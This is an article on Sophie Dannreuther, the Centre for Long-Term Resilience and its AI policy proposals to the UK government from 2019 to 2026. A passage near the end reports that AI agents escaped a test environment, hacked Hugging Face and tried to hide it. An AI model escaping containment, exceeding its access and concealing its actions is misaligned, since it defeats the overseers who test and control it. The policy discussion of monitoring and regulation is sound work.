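# Sophie Dannreuther and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience: AI policy advice to the UK government

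## Dannreuther, the founding of CLTR and its first AI proposals, 2019 to 2022

Sophie Dannreuther is a former British civil servant who co-founded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that advises the UK government on extreme risks. By this CLTR means high-impact threats with global reach, such as severe pandemics and serious harm from artificial intelligence. Dannreuther was its director, and her co-founder, Angus Mercer, was its chief executive. She co-wrote CLTR's first substantial statement on AI, a report published in June 2021, but her name is on little of what followed. From 2022, specialist staff took over the AI work, including the response to the government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation and a later proposal for reporting AI incidents.

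### From Whitehall to a think tank

Dannreuther worked across seven government departments before she turned to extreme risks. According to a profile by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre where she held an affiliation, her most recent posts were strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office and policy and partnerships officer at the Department for International Development. While in government she also co-founded HIPE, a grassroots organisation that helps civil servants have more impact in their careers. Mercer had advised on policy in the Secretary of State's office at the Department for International Development. Neither founder came from AI research. At CLTR, according to the Cambridge profile, Dannreuther led dealings with academics and work on institutional decision-making and on communicating extreme risks.

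Dannreuther and Mercer left Whitehall in November 2019, according to *The woman preparing the UK for extreme risks* (2022), Prospect's interview with her. Companies House's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, the entry for the company behind CLTR (first called Alpenglow), lists Mercer as a director from 11 November that year and Dannreuther from 18 December 2020. Her later appointment may explain why some accounts of the founding differ; TIME gives the year as 2020. She told Prospect that people often didn't know much about extreme risks in 2019, and that the pandemic had since given many more of them personal experience of one.

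CLTR had no staff beyond its founders for its first two years, until it made the hires reported in *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team*. Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher on AI ethics and policy, joined in March 2022 as head of AI policy, to develop CLTR's AI recommendations and argue for them in government. By 2024 Dannreuther had a second title, head of external affairs, and CLTR's *Our Team* page listed two AI policy managers besides Whittlestone.

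Dannreuther stopped being a director of the company on 31 December 2024, according to Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, a digest of the register's filings. The filing does not show when she stopped working for CLTR, so the end of 2024 is best read as the date by which she had given up formal control.

Most of the early money came from philanthropists concerned with the long-term future. By June 2022 CLTR had received more than $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $100,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, according to its entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good). The entry also lists more than £1 million from a private foundation and $100,000 from the Powoki Foundation. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, also gave general support. CLTR's *About* page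 includes some ideas of effective altruism among its inspirations, along with private-sector risk management and social justice.

### Three kinds of AI risk

In the interview, published in December 2022, Dannreuther sorted the risks from AI into three kinds. The first is accidents, which range from a driverless car hitting a pedestrian to the collapse of a national transport network. The second is deliberate misuse. Once AI runs inside critical national infrastructure, she said, malicious actors could do sudden harm to many people. The third is structural risk, in which whoever can use AI to "set up a system of the world that works for you" might lock in a set of values, or a way of living, in a form that was "pretty irreversible".

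The AI chapter of *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) opens with the same scheme, citing a Lawfare article that distinguishes accidents, misuse and structure. The labels match, but the contents differ somewhat. The report's example of misuse is synthetic images and videos that disrupt politics, and it discusses critical systems such as energy under accidents. Its examples of structural risk are entrenched discrimination, rapid unemployment, and power concentrated in a few companies or states. Dannreuther's worry in the interview about values that nobody can dislodge goes further, since a later government could at least try to undo unemployment or discrimination. It is closer to the report's definition of existential risk, which covers the permanent destruction of humanity's potential as well as its extinction.

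One danger, a human-level AI whose objectives diverge from human values, fits the three categories badly. Ord and colleagues treat it as a separate extreme risk and cite a survey of hundreds of scientists whose median date for human-level AI was 2040. Prospect's interviewer placed the related problem of programming contradictory human values into a machine that follows instructions literally under accidents.

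Dannreuther was more cautious about numbers than her co-author, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk* (Ord, 2021), a working paper behind the 2021 report, gives his figure for unaligned AI alone as about one in ten. When Prospect raised the subject, Dannreuther hesitated to make a similar calculation and described herself as an optimist. The report presents Ord's estimate as his own, from his book *The Precipice*, so her name on the report does not commit her to it.

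### The AI chapter of Future Proof

CLTR published the report on 2 June 2021, when the pandemic had made ministers unusually receptive to warnings of disaster. Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther were the report's lead authors. Three other people contributed to the AI chapter: Whittlestone, then still at Cambridge; Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford; and Jade Leung, who advised the AI company OpenAI on governance and policy and sat on CLTR's board. BusinessCloud reported that Leung later took a UK government post on AI, working with the Prime Minister. The credits do not show who drafted which proposal. These three contributors probably supplied most of the technical content, and Dannreuther probably shaped it for officials.

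The contributors rated the government's attention to AI "amber", meaning there was some policy focus, but not much. They praised the bodies it had set up, such as the Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, but objected that policymakers often talked about bias, transparency and accountability while spending very little on the wider range of risks that safety researchers had in mind. They made five recommendations for action within twelve months.

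The first proposal was to give government the capacity to track progress in AI, at £600,000 a year. Without it, the contributors argued, the UK would only ever react. Ord says the money would pay for six senior experts, at about £95,000 each including office costs. They would measure such things as the movement of AI talent, access to computing power and how quickly industry adopts the technology.

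The next proposal was to spend £1.5 million a year on technical staff. It was modelled on TechCongress, an American scheme that places technologists with members of Congress. The British version would put experts into Parliament and the civil service, with dedicated posts in departments such as the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, and would pay for existing officials to train in machine learning.

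The third recommendation, which had no price attached, was that the UK should keep AI out of its nuclear command, control and communication systems, publicly commit to doing so and press other states to follow. Based on the history of nuclear near misses, the contributors thought automation would raise the chance of an accidental launch without a matching benefit. They also wanted the UK to renounce cyber operations, including intelligence gathering, against the nuclear command systems of states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

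The fourth recommendation, at £200,000 a year, would stress-test computer and AI systems from development to retirement. Friendly hackers would attack the government's own systems, and incentives would reward people for reporting flaws rather than playing them down. The last recommendation, also without a price, concerned the Ministry of Defence's definition of an autonomous weapon, which required the weapon to understand "higher-level intent and direction". No system in development could do this. The contributors pointed out that, with this definition, Britain could hardly take part in international talks about the weapons other countries called autonomous.

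The three priced items come to £2.3 million a year. In a separate chapter on research, Ord and colleagues proposed spending £35 million a year on a pool of computing resources that researchers could use free or at a discount for AI safety and socially beneficial applications. They argued that many recent breakthroughs had depended on more computing than universities could afford, so research leaned towards short-term aims.

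The five recommendations cover monitoring, expertise and testing. None would place a duty on private AI developers, and the report does not propose licensing them. The closest it comes to proposing a regulator is a Defence Software Safety Authority, which would cost £5 million a year and cover only military systems. The report is not opposed to regulation in general, since its biosecurity chapter recommends requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen those orders for dangerous pathogens. A likelier reason for the difference is that in 2021 the government had little means of knowing what AI companies were building. The report did present tracking AI progress as a basis for future regulation.

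### One risk through three lines of defence

The report's most detailed proposal on the machinery of government covers all extreme risks, including AI. It adopts the "three lines of defence" structure common in finance, which separates the people who own a risk from those who oversee its management and those who audit both. Sam Hilton, a researcher affiliated with the Cambridge centre, contributed the chapter, and Ord supplied the staffing and cost details.

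One example is the risk that an AI system helping to balance the electricity grid fails. A new Chief Risk Officer would assign this risk to a minister, in 2021 presumably the Business Secretary, whose department also covered energy. The first line would be a small unit inside that department. Ord planned an Artificial Intelligence Risk Unit of three civil servants, costing £260,000 a year, who would have to find out which operators relied on such systems and plan how to prevent or cope with a failure.

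The second line is the Chief Risk Officer's Office for Risk Management, where one official would deal with AI policy. The Office would check whether the department's plan was fit for purpose. It would also rate the country's vulnerability, based on how likely the failure is, how good the existing safeguards are and how quickly the harm would arrive. If the plan fell short, the Chief Risk Officer would hold the minister to account.

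A National Extreme Risks Institute, outside government and accountable to Parliament, would form the third line. Its AI expert would reassess the grid risk, look for weaknesses in the department's plan and send recommendations to the Chief Risk Officer, whose Office would carry them out. The Chief Risk Officer would answer to both an independent Oversight Committee and a senior official, so that no single superior could suppress bad news.

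Ord proposed a separate unit for the electrical grid, possibly in the same department, and gave military AI to a third unit at the Ministry of Defence. The model works best when one body is clearly responsible for a risk, but responsibility for AI is split among several. It would therefore depend heavily on the Chief Risk Officer's authority over ministers, and neither text specifies a sanction to enforce that authority.

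Ord and colleagues also addressed the objection that the structure might become a silo. They replied that the problem was more one of accountability than coordination, because long-term risks lose out to urgent business when no single person is responsible for them. As a lighter option, they suggested widening the National Audit Office's remit, which would keep the audit function but lack the expertise. They estimated that the full scheme would cost £8.3 million a year. About half of that was a fund for carrying out the experts' first recommendations. In Ord's costings, more than half of the fund was for AI, so the report's separate totals for AI and risk management appear to overlap.

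Dannreuther returned to the subject under her own name in December 2022, when she and James Ginns, CLTR's head of risk management policy, wrote the centre's *Response to the UK Government’s National Resilience Framework*. They called the framework "a welcome first step". According to CLTR's *Our Work*, the centre was still briefing Labour representatives on a "three lines" structure in spring 2024, which suggests that the government of the day had not yet accepted the model.

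### The claim about the National AI Strategy

Supporters of CLTR in the effective altruism movement have made a stronger claim of influence, crediting *Future Proof* with a passage in the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021. Much of the strategy is about making Britain "a global superpower in AI", but this passage acknowledges the long-term risk from a general AI that is not aligned with human aims.

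The timing is consistent with that. In March 2021 the government promised an AI strategy in its Integrated Review of security and foreign policy, and in June Ord and colleagues addressed their report partly to the "upcoming" document. In July the Cabinet Office minister Penny Mordaunt spoke of the need to understand humanity's prospects against AI, in a remark that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience later quoted. The strategy came out less than four months after the report.

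But the Integrated Review had committed the government to prepare for low-probability catastrophic risks before the report was published. Ord and Whittlestone, who both worked on the report, could also have suggested the idea to officials separately. Ord had advised the Prime Minister's office and the Cabinet Office, and Whittlestone had advised the Office for AI while at Cambridge, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience noted when it hired her. It is plausible that the report influenced the strategy, but proving it would require drafts of the strategy from before and after June 2021, a record of a meeting at which officials took up the point, or confirmation from someone who drafted the passage. An acknowledgement of the risk was also less than the report sought, since none of its five AI recommendations was for such a statement.

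### The proposals of 2022

After Whittlestone joined, CLTR's AI work grew more specific. Her first large submission went to a government review of the country's computing needs in August 2022 (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2022, in *Future of compute review*). She prepared it with two Cambridge researchers, Shahar Avin and Katherine Collins, and with Jack Clark and Jared Mueller of the AI company Anthropic. The subject was again public computing power for researchers, but with a condition added. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, 2023) refers to the submission for the details of "tiered access", under which anyone who wanted a larger share would have to demonstrate responsible use or open their systems to outside review. *Future Proof* had proposed the computing pool as a subsidy for good causes, and tiered access would also make it a means of supervision, though only over those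 who chose to apply.

CLTR published a set of AI policy proposals on 22 September 2022, along with companion sets on biosecurity and risk management. Four days later it posted Whittlestone's response to the Office for AI's policy paper on regulation, and in November she co-wrote evidence for a House of Commons inquiry into the governance of AI. CLTR credits both to her. In its list of posts from those months, the only policy text signed by Dannreuther is the response on resilience that she wrote with Ginns.

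## The 2023 white paper consultation and the case for regulating foundation models

On 29 March 2023 the UK government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, and asked for comments. Ministers proposed to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress (a way for people to challenge harmful decisions). There would be no AI regulator and, at first, no new law. Ministers expected to later give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the principles, unless monitoring showed that the duty was unnecessary.

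The white paper gives the example of a fictional recruitment firm that uses AI to shortlist job applicants. The equality and data protection regulators would work with the inspectorate for employment agencies on joint guidance, which could cover how to detect bias and how applicants might contest a rejection. A central function inside government would support the regulators by keeping a register of AI risks across the economy, looking for risks that no regulator covered and judging whether the arrangement was working. Its remit would include risks of "high impact but low probability", such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence.

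This arrangement suits a shortlisting tool better than a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model on which many applications are built. Ministers acknowledged that large language models, the kind of foundation model behind ChatGPT, were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one could quickly affect every product built on it. But they thought it "premature" to regulate such models specifically, because this might stifle innovation. They did float one measure, a legal duty to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

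### CLTR's reply

CLTR replied within a few months to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for the white paper. CLTR's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* names only the organisation, so it gives no reason to credit Dannreuther personally with the content.

CLTR thought the white paper showed "real promise". It particularly welcomed the commitment to accountability across an AI system's life, from the developer who trains a model to the business that uses it, and the recognition that foundation models might need different rules from sector-specific applications. Both were intentions more than measures, since ministers had written that it was too soon to decide who should be liable for what, and that putting too much responsibility on foundation model developers would hamper innovation.

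CLTR had already raised the subject in September 2022, in Whittlestone's *Response to “Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI”*. She agreed that regulation by context had many advantages, but doubted that it could keep up with increasingly general systems. She asked for a central body to monitor progress in AI, and for the coming white paper to consider foundation models. The white paper dealt with both. But more than 130 organisations and individuals had commented on the earlier policy paper, and the government reported that many had argued for stronger central coordination, so CLTR was at most one of several influences.

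By mid-2023 CLTR thought parts of the white paper were "at risk of quickly becoming outdated". It pointed to growing concern about risks to society as a whole, the government's new commitment to lead the world in AI safety, and a surge of private investment, including the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind. Things had moved even faster than it expected in 2022. The white paper's view that it was too early to act on foundation models was probably most open to this criticism, since it depended on having time to watch and wait.

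### Four sources of risk

CLTR sorted the risks by where they originate, so that policymakers could see where to intervene. Model development risks arise when training produces dangerous capabilities. Proliferation risks arise when malicious people can misuse a model that is widely accessible without safeguards. Deployment risks come from careless use in high-stakes settings, where a failure could cause a catastrophic accident or damage critical infrastructure. The last category, wider societal impacts, covers the longer-term effects of adoption, such as economic displacement, geopolitical tension and the erosion of democracy.

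Three of these correspond roughly to the misuse, accidents and structural risks that Dannreuther had described to Prospect in December 2022. The new category, model development, covers AI systems that pursue goals their users did not set, a danger that fitted the older scheme badly. CLTR's wording conflates this danger with that of harmful capabilities, which it says "could allow models to adopt goals different from those specified by the user". A model that can write effective malware, for example, is dangerous even if it follows its user's instructions exactly.

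CLTR believed regulation should have three aims. The first is for government to learn how companies develop and use AI, where risk management is lacking and how the public experiences any harm. The second is to turn that knowledge into best practice for developers, companies and users. The third is to equip regulators with incentives and penalties to make people follow it. Each aim depends on the one before, which helps to explain why CLTR emphasised information so heavily.

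### The recommendations

CLTR wanted technical standards, set by government, and guidance on good practice straight away, and it wanted both "required" of everyone who builds, deploys or uses a foundation model. This would reduce the risks from careless deployment and some kinds of misuse. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, CLTR asked government only to lay the groundwork for regulation aimed at dangerous capabilities and broader misuse. Requiring standards goes well beyond the white paper, in which regulators would only encourage companies to adopt them. It is also unclear who would enforce the requirement, because no existing regulator was responsible for foundation models as such.

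Under a voluntary information-sharing pilot, leading AI companies would tell government about the computing power they used and the results of their capability evaluations. These evaluations test what a model can do, especially abilities that could cause serious harm. The pilot would mainly address risks from model development, because officials could learn of a dangerous capability before the public could use it.

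In June 2023, after interviews with policy researchers, officials and staff at AI companies, Mulani and Whittlestone set out a reporting system in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. Companies would file a "training run report" before training a model, update it during training, and complete it before and after release. Ideally, officials would have the report at least a month before training and again a month before release. It would list the tests run and their results, the number and type of chips, and where the computing took place. A policy manager and two technical experts, probably in the Office for AI, would analyse the reports and advise regulators, standards bodies and national security officials.

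Three companies had just promised the government early access to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone thought this was useful but not enough, because officials lacked the expertise to run some of the tests, could not learn everything by using a model, and would get access only after training was over. They also thought information was getting scarcer. OpenAI, for instance, had declined to disclose the computing power used to train GPT-4.

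CLTR endorsed the central function and asked the government to run it on the "three lines of defence" model, which *Future Proof* had proposed in 2021 for all extreme risks. Presumably, departments or regulators would own particular AI risks, the central function would oversee them, and an independent body would check the results. This recommendation alone would give companies no new duties, but they would know which part of government to deal with. It addresses risks from any of the four sources that might otherwise fall outside every regulator's remit.

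The white paper allowed for this. Ministers had promised to learn from sectors with highly developed risk management, and accepted that a more independent body might eventually take over the central functions. An outside auditor would be most useful until then, because the same part of government would design the framework, run it and judge its success, partly by whether it supported innovation.

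### One model through the framework

Suppose a London company trains a general-purpose model to write software. A month before training starts, it reports the intended use and the planned computing power to the Office for AI. Officials then know that the model will be large, but not yet what it will be able to do. Halfway through training, a capability evaluation shows that the model can find and exploit flaws in the software that controls power stations. The company adds this to its report, and the government's experts warn the security services and the energy department.

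The other two recommendations then apply. The central function enters the risk in its register and makes sure that someone is responsible for it, probably the energy department for attacks on the grid. The department asks operators to fix the flaws, the central function checks the department's plan, and an auditor checks both bodies. Meanwhile, the standards for foundation models specify further tests for the company to run and safeguards for it to add before release.

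If the company publishes the model for anyone to download, the danger is proliferation, because criminals can strip out the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. If it keeps control of the model and sells an electricity network access to it, the main danger is in deployment, for example if the model shuts down a substation while trying to repair it. A wider societal impact might come years later, if many networks depend on similar models and have few engineers left who could run the grid by hand.

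The framework is weakest in the month before release. Officials know about the capability, but the pilot gives them no power to delay the launch. Only binding rules for frontier AI could give them that power, and CLTR was asking government to prepare for those rules, not yet to make them. The company could also have stayed out of the pilot, or avoided running the test in case it found something awkward. Mulani and Whittlestone anticipated that companies might avoid testing, and suggested assurances about how government would use the information, possibly including protection from liability. That protection might make companies less careful, since they would have less fear of being sued.

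### The briefing with CETaS

CLTR developed the framework further in August 2023 with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani et al., 2023), which Whittlestone co-wrote but Dannreuther did not, describes the UK as "inadequately resilient" to AI risks. It groups those risks by three stages in a system's life: design, training and testing; immediate deployment and usage; and longer-term deployment and diffusion.

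Proliferation is no longer a separate category. Model theft now falls mainly under the first stage, and open release and malicious use fall under the second. The paper also separated dangerous capabilities from misalignment, the problem that no known method ensures a system will follow its designer's exact intentions, and explained that misalignment makes dangerous capabilities worse.

The list of harms is also much longer than the one in the summary of CLTR's consultation response. Janjeva and colleagues listed privacy and the environmental impact of computing under the training stage. They listed discrimination in policing and healthcare under diffusion, along with the treatment of poorly paid workers who label graphic material for AI companies. They set out 25 policy options, arranged by stage and by CLTR's three aims. The main ones differ considerably in legal force.

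| Policy option | What it would involve | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Model reporting | Developers share a model's purpose, computing use, test results and details of its training data | Left open |
| Outside audits | Independent experts test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release | Encouraged |
| Assessment and monitoring | Developers assess impacts before release and watch for problems afterwards | "Requirements", but no law specified |
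| Red lines | No autonomous AI agents in control of functions such as power supply or the nuclear deterrent | Policy documents or codes of practice |
| Registration | Developers of the most sophisticated language models give government basic information | Binding |
| Licensing | Developers need permission, which could depend on computing use, capabilities or intended uses | Binding |
| Liability | Developers answer in law for harm their systems cause | Binding |
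| Export controls and investment screening | Government restricts sales of AI technology and foreign investment in it | Binding, under powers government already had |

The authors cautiously recommended that policymakers "explore" the strongest options, which were licensing, registration and liability. They suggested starting with registration and warned that a licensing regime could take many years to develop. Their recommendation on red lines was firmer, and applied the position *Future Proof* had taken on nuclear command systems to other critical infrastructure. But a red line in a code of practice binds a company only if some other rule makes the code enforceable.

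### Light touch, present harms and extreme risks

Business groups mostly wanted fewer binding rules than CLTR did. The CBI, which represents more than 1,100 companies, opposed even the modest legal duty on regulators that ministers had in mind for later. In *AI regulation*, the CBI also asked the government to keep technical standards voluntary and to give the central body neither enforcement powers nor a formal legal basis. UK Finance, the banking trade body, similarly argued in *AI Whitepaper* (2023) that guidance for each sector could adapt to new technology more easily than primary legislation.

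The CBI and CLTR both supported a central function and both thought AI was changing fast. The CBI concluded that concrete rules would soon be out of date, while CLTR concluded that a government without rules or information would always be reacting to the last release. The CBI has a good case where the risk depends on the use. In evidence published by UK Parliament, one witness contrasted a language model that writes poetry with one that recommends medical treatment, and thought existing regulators might be best placed to deal with the difference. The CBI's argument is much weaker for capabilities a model has before anyone chooses a use for it. A health regulator and a financial regulator could each supervise their own sector perfectly and still have no say over whether a company releases a model that can attack power stations.

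Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, thought the government had given regulators too little money and legal power, and had neglected the public and civil society. It also warned that focusing too much on "remote and extreme risks" could lead the government to overlook "near-term harms and benefits". Officials, parliamentary time and money are limited, so work on hypothetical catastrophes could displace work on harms that people already suffer.

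CLTR's text offers a partial answer, that the same machinery can serve both purposes. CLTR wanted government to know how the public experiences harm, and it counted economic displacement and damage to democracy among its four kinds of risk. Mulani and Whittlestone's training run reports would cover tests for bias as well as for help with cyberattacks. Janjeva and colleagues went further. They described present-day harms as "largely unaddressed", wanted policymakers to learn from people whom AI had already harmed, and thought it often more constructive to classify risks by something other than whether they were existential. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, similarly but independently concluded in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that the solutions to documented harms and to supposed existential risks probably depend on the same institutional capabilities.

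This answers the claim that the two concerns are incompatible, but not the worry about priorities. Janjeva and colleagues deliberately avoided comparing risks, so a minister with one spare team cannot use their framework to decide whether to assign it to dangerous capabilities or to discrimination. CLTR's three recommendations do imply an order of priority, since two of them concern foundation models alone.

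One of the briefing's own examples was the Department for Work and Pensions' use of machine learning to predict which new claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit, might be fraudulent or incorrect. Such a specialised system would fall outside both CLTR's standards for foundation models and its information-sharing pilot. The central function might record the risk of unfair treatment, but a wrongly flagged claimant would gain no new means of redress, because the white paper created none and CLTR's three recommendations did not include one.

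## The Bletchley summit, the AI Safety Institute and binding rules for frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Since 2021, CLTR had been asking ministers to take extreme risks from AI seriously, and now the Prime Minister was inviting other governments to do the same. There is little public information about CLTR's part in the summit.

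### CLTR at Bletchley

CLTR attended the Bletchley summit and is on the government's list of participants, among the academic and civil society organisations. The list includes only organisations, so it doesn't show whether Dannreuther went. Ministers had also consulted widely beforehand. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's summary of those consultations, the technology secretary thanked a broad group of business leaders, academics and civil society for shaping the discussions.

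In the months before the summit, CLTR published the August briefing with CETaS and a paper on how AI could help people develop biological weapons. The second paper came out on 18 October, according to CLTR's list of its work. Misuse of frontier AI was a main topic at the summit, but the paper's timing does not show that delegates used it.

When CLTR announced its 2023 annual report in November 2024, it called 2023 "a pivotal year" and described the UK as a world leader in AI safety, but did not claim credit for the summit. Longterm Wiki's *2023 Annual Report*, an outside summary, credits CLTR with contributions to the summit and to related international initiatives, but gives no details. CLTR's presence is therefore well attested, but its influence on the outcome is unknown.

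More is known about the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, but only from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) itself. CLTR says it commented on the interim version of an international scientific report on advanced AI and took part in a roundtable with the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and a junior minister. Such access is normal for an established think tank. It shows that ministers were willing to listen, but not whether they changed anything as a result.

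### An institute without powers

Two results of the summit mattered for CLTR's agenda. The countries attending recognised in the Bletchley Declaration that frontier AI needed joint work on safety. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls the declaration a landmark agreement. Governments and leading companies also agreed that states should have a role in testing the most capable models before release, and Britain set up the AI Safety Institute to do its share of that testing.

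Ministers said from the start that the institute was not a regulator. It could ask a company for a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the company and the government. But it had no power to demand a model, or to delay a launch if the results were bad.

The AI Safety Institute grew quickly within those limits. In an early progress report, it said it had hired 23 technical researchers, planned to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and had begun testing models before release. By October 2026 it had more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI.

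The institute's access to models was less dependable. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that in 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release. Refusal broke the agreement made at the summit, so the committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused, which was about the strongest penalty available.

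Jade Leung, who sat on CLTR's board in 2021, became the institute's chief technology officer. Her background in AI governance offered plenty of reasons to appoint her, so her appointment does not show that CLTR shaped the institute.

CLTR's spring 2024 list of its main AI publications includes no paper on the institute's design or independence, but CLTR's "three lines of defence" model suggests a criticism. In that model the auditor is outside the organisation it audits, whereas the institute was part of DSIT, which was also trying to attract AI investment. The institute also relied on the companies it tested for access to their models. It could give expert help to officials who oversee AI risks, but it was poorly placed to audit them or the companies.

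### The government's reply of February 2024

The government replied to the white paper consultation on 6 February 2024 and kept the white paper's approach. But ministers now accepted that "binding requirements" would be necessary at some point, according to a law firm's summary co-written by Jones. They said they would legislate only once they were confident it was right to do so, and they set no date. This was a change of direction, because in March 2023 they had thought it premature to regulate foundation models at all.

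CLTR and the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) both published responses the next day. Michael Birtwistle, the institute's associate director, credited ministers with strengthening an approach that had begun as light-touch and welcomed their acknowledgement that AI was already doing harm in many everyday settings.

By then the government had partly met the first recommendation in CLTR's advice of June 2023, which was for mandatory standards on foundation models and preparation for regulating frontier AI. Shortly before the summit, DSIT had published a guide to safety practices for frontier companies, and several leading companies had published their own policies at the government's request. These measures were voluntary and covered a few developers rather than everyone who used their models. The government did go some way towards the second half of the recommendation by accepting that binding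 rules would come eventually.

The voluntary information-sharing pilot was somewhat more successful. The institute's tests gave officials their own evidence of what some models could do, which is arguably more reliable than a company's account of its own tests. But CLTR's staff had wanted routine reports that began before training. An institute that receives a nearly finished model learns about a dangerous capability late, and may not learn about it at all if the company declines to share the model.

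On the third recommendation, ministers had set up the central function, which was the government's idea rather than CLTR's, but had not organised it on the three lines model. The pilot is also hard to attribute to CLTR, because companies had already promised early access to their models when CLTR's staff published their scheme. CLTR's advice was close to where policy was going, so its effect is hard to isolate.

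### Risk governance inside AI companies

In spring 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience said it was still working with policy teams across DSIT on several aspects of frontier AI regulation. It had also finished a brief for the department on how frontier developers should govern risk. The brief was meant to inform future regulation of how companies manage risk and to improve their existing practices.

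In the version it published that July, CLTR again recommended the three lines model, this time inside each company. If a company were about to release a model that could find flaws in banking software, the team that built it would be the first line, and would have to assess the danger and add safeguards. The second line would be a separate risk department, led by an executive senior enough to object, which would check that work and could take a disagreement to the chief executive. The third line, internal auditors, would check whether both groups had done their jobs, and would report to the board rather than to the managers who want to launch.

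This addresses a weakness in the information-sharing pilot, because a company with a strong risk department is more likely to run a test that could embarrass it and less likely to hide the result. The proposal also requires nothing technically new, since banks have organised themselves this way for years.

In 2013, though, a parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the three lines model had given banks a false sense of security before the financial crisis. Staff in the second line often lacked the status to overrule colleagues who brought in the money. An AI company racing its competitors could easily have the same problem. The model also doesn't settle how much risk to the public is acceptable, and a company that decides this for itself can follow every procedure and still release something dangerous. Both problems are reasons to pair the model with outside rules, which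 may be why CLTR wrote the brief with regulation in mind.

### Labour's promised bill

Labour won the general election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, contained a similar commitment. Ministers postponed a bill more than once in 2025. By October 2026 the government still had not introduced one, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government a power to make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but it had not yet used that power.

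CLTR had meanwhile expanded its proposals for the law. In 2023 it wanted mandatory standards for foundation models, and in its 2024 brief it anticipated legal duties on how frontier companies manage risk. It later added proposals on incident reporting and on emergency powers for ministers. It has been more tentative about licensing, which it only recommended exploring in its briefing with CETaS. In December 2025 CLTR published a paper on UK leadership in frontier AI governance. Dannreuther had ceased to be a director a year earlier, so the paper should not be credited to her.

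Events in the summer of 2026 put the bill back on the agenda. Rough describes one case in which AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment, hacked into the machine learning company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. This happened during an internal evaluation, before any release, so rules that apply only when a company puts a model on the market would have taken effect too late.

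Ministers sent mixed signals that autumn. In a letter on 23 September, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government was still considering the full range of interventions. Soon afterwards he told an audience at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

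The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating the position. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil claim by the owner, and a developer with licences can train any model. Copyright also does little about models trained abroad, and almost all the frontier models that worry British ministers come from other countries. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK.

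By 12 October the tone had changed again. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but not to rely on law alone. He compared the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Parliament created after earlier laws to protect child workers had failed for lack of enforcement. The comparison is a good argument for expertise, but it only partly supports the institute as it stands, because the factory inspectors had legal powers to enter mills and enforce the rules.

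A few days later the government tabled a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If that reading is right, a cyber security bill would supply some of the power to compel companies that the institute has always lacked. Ministers would still choose when to use that power, so it would not amount to a standing duty on every frontier developer.

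Byrne's committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wanted considerably more. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, listed ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, including no legal powers to obtain models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. The MPs also proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. CLTR's voluntary pilot of 2023 would have narrowed the gaps in obtaining models and checking safety claims, but not closed them.

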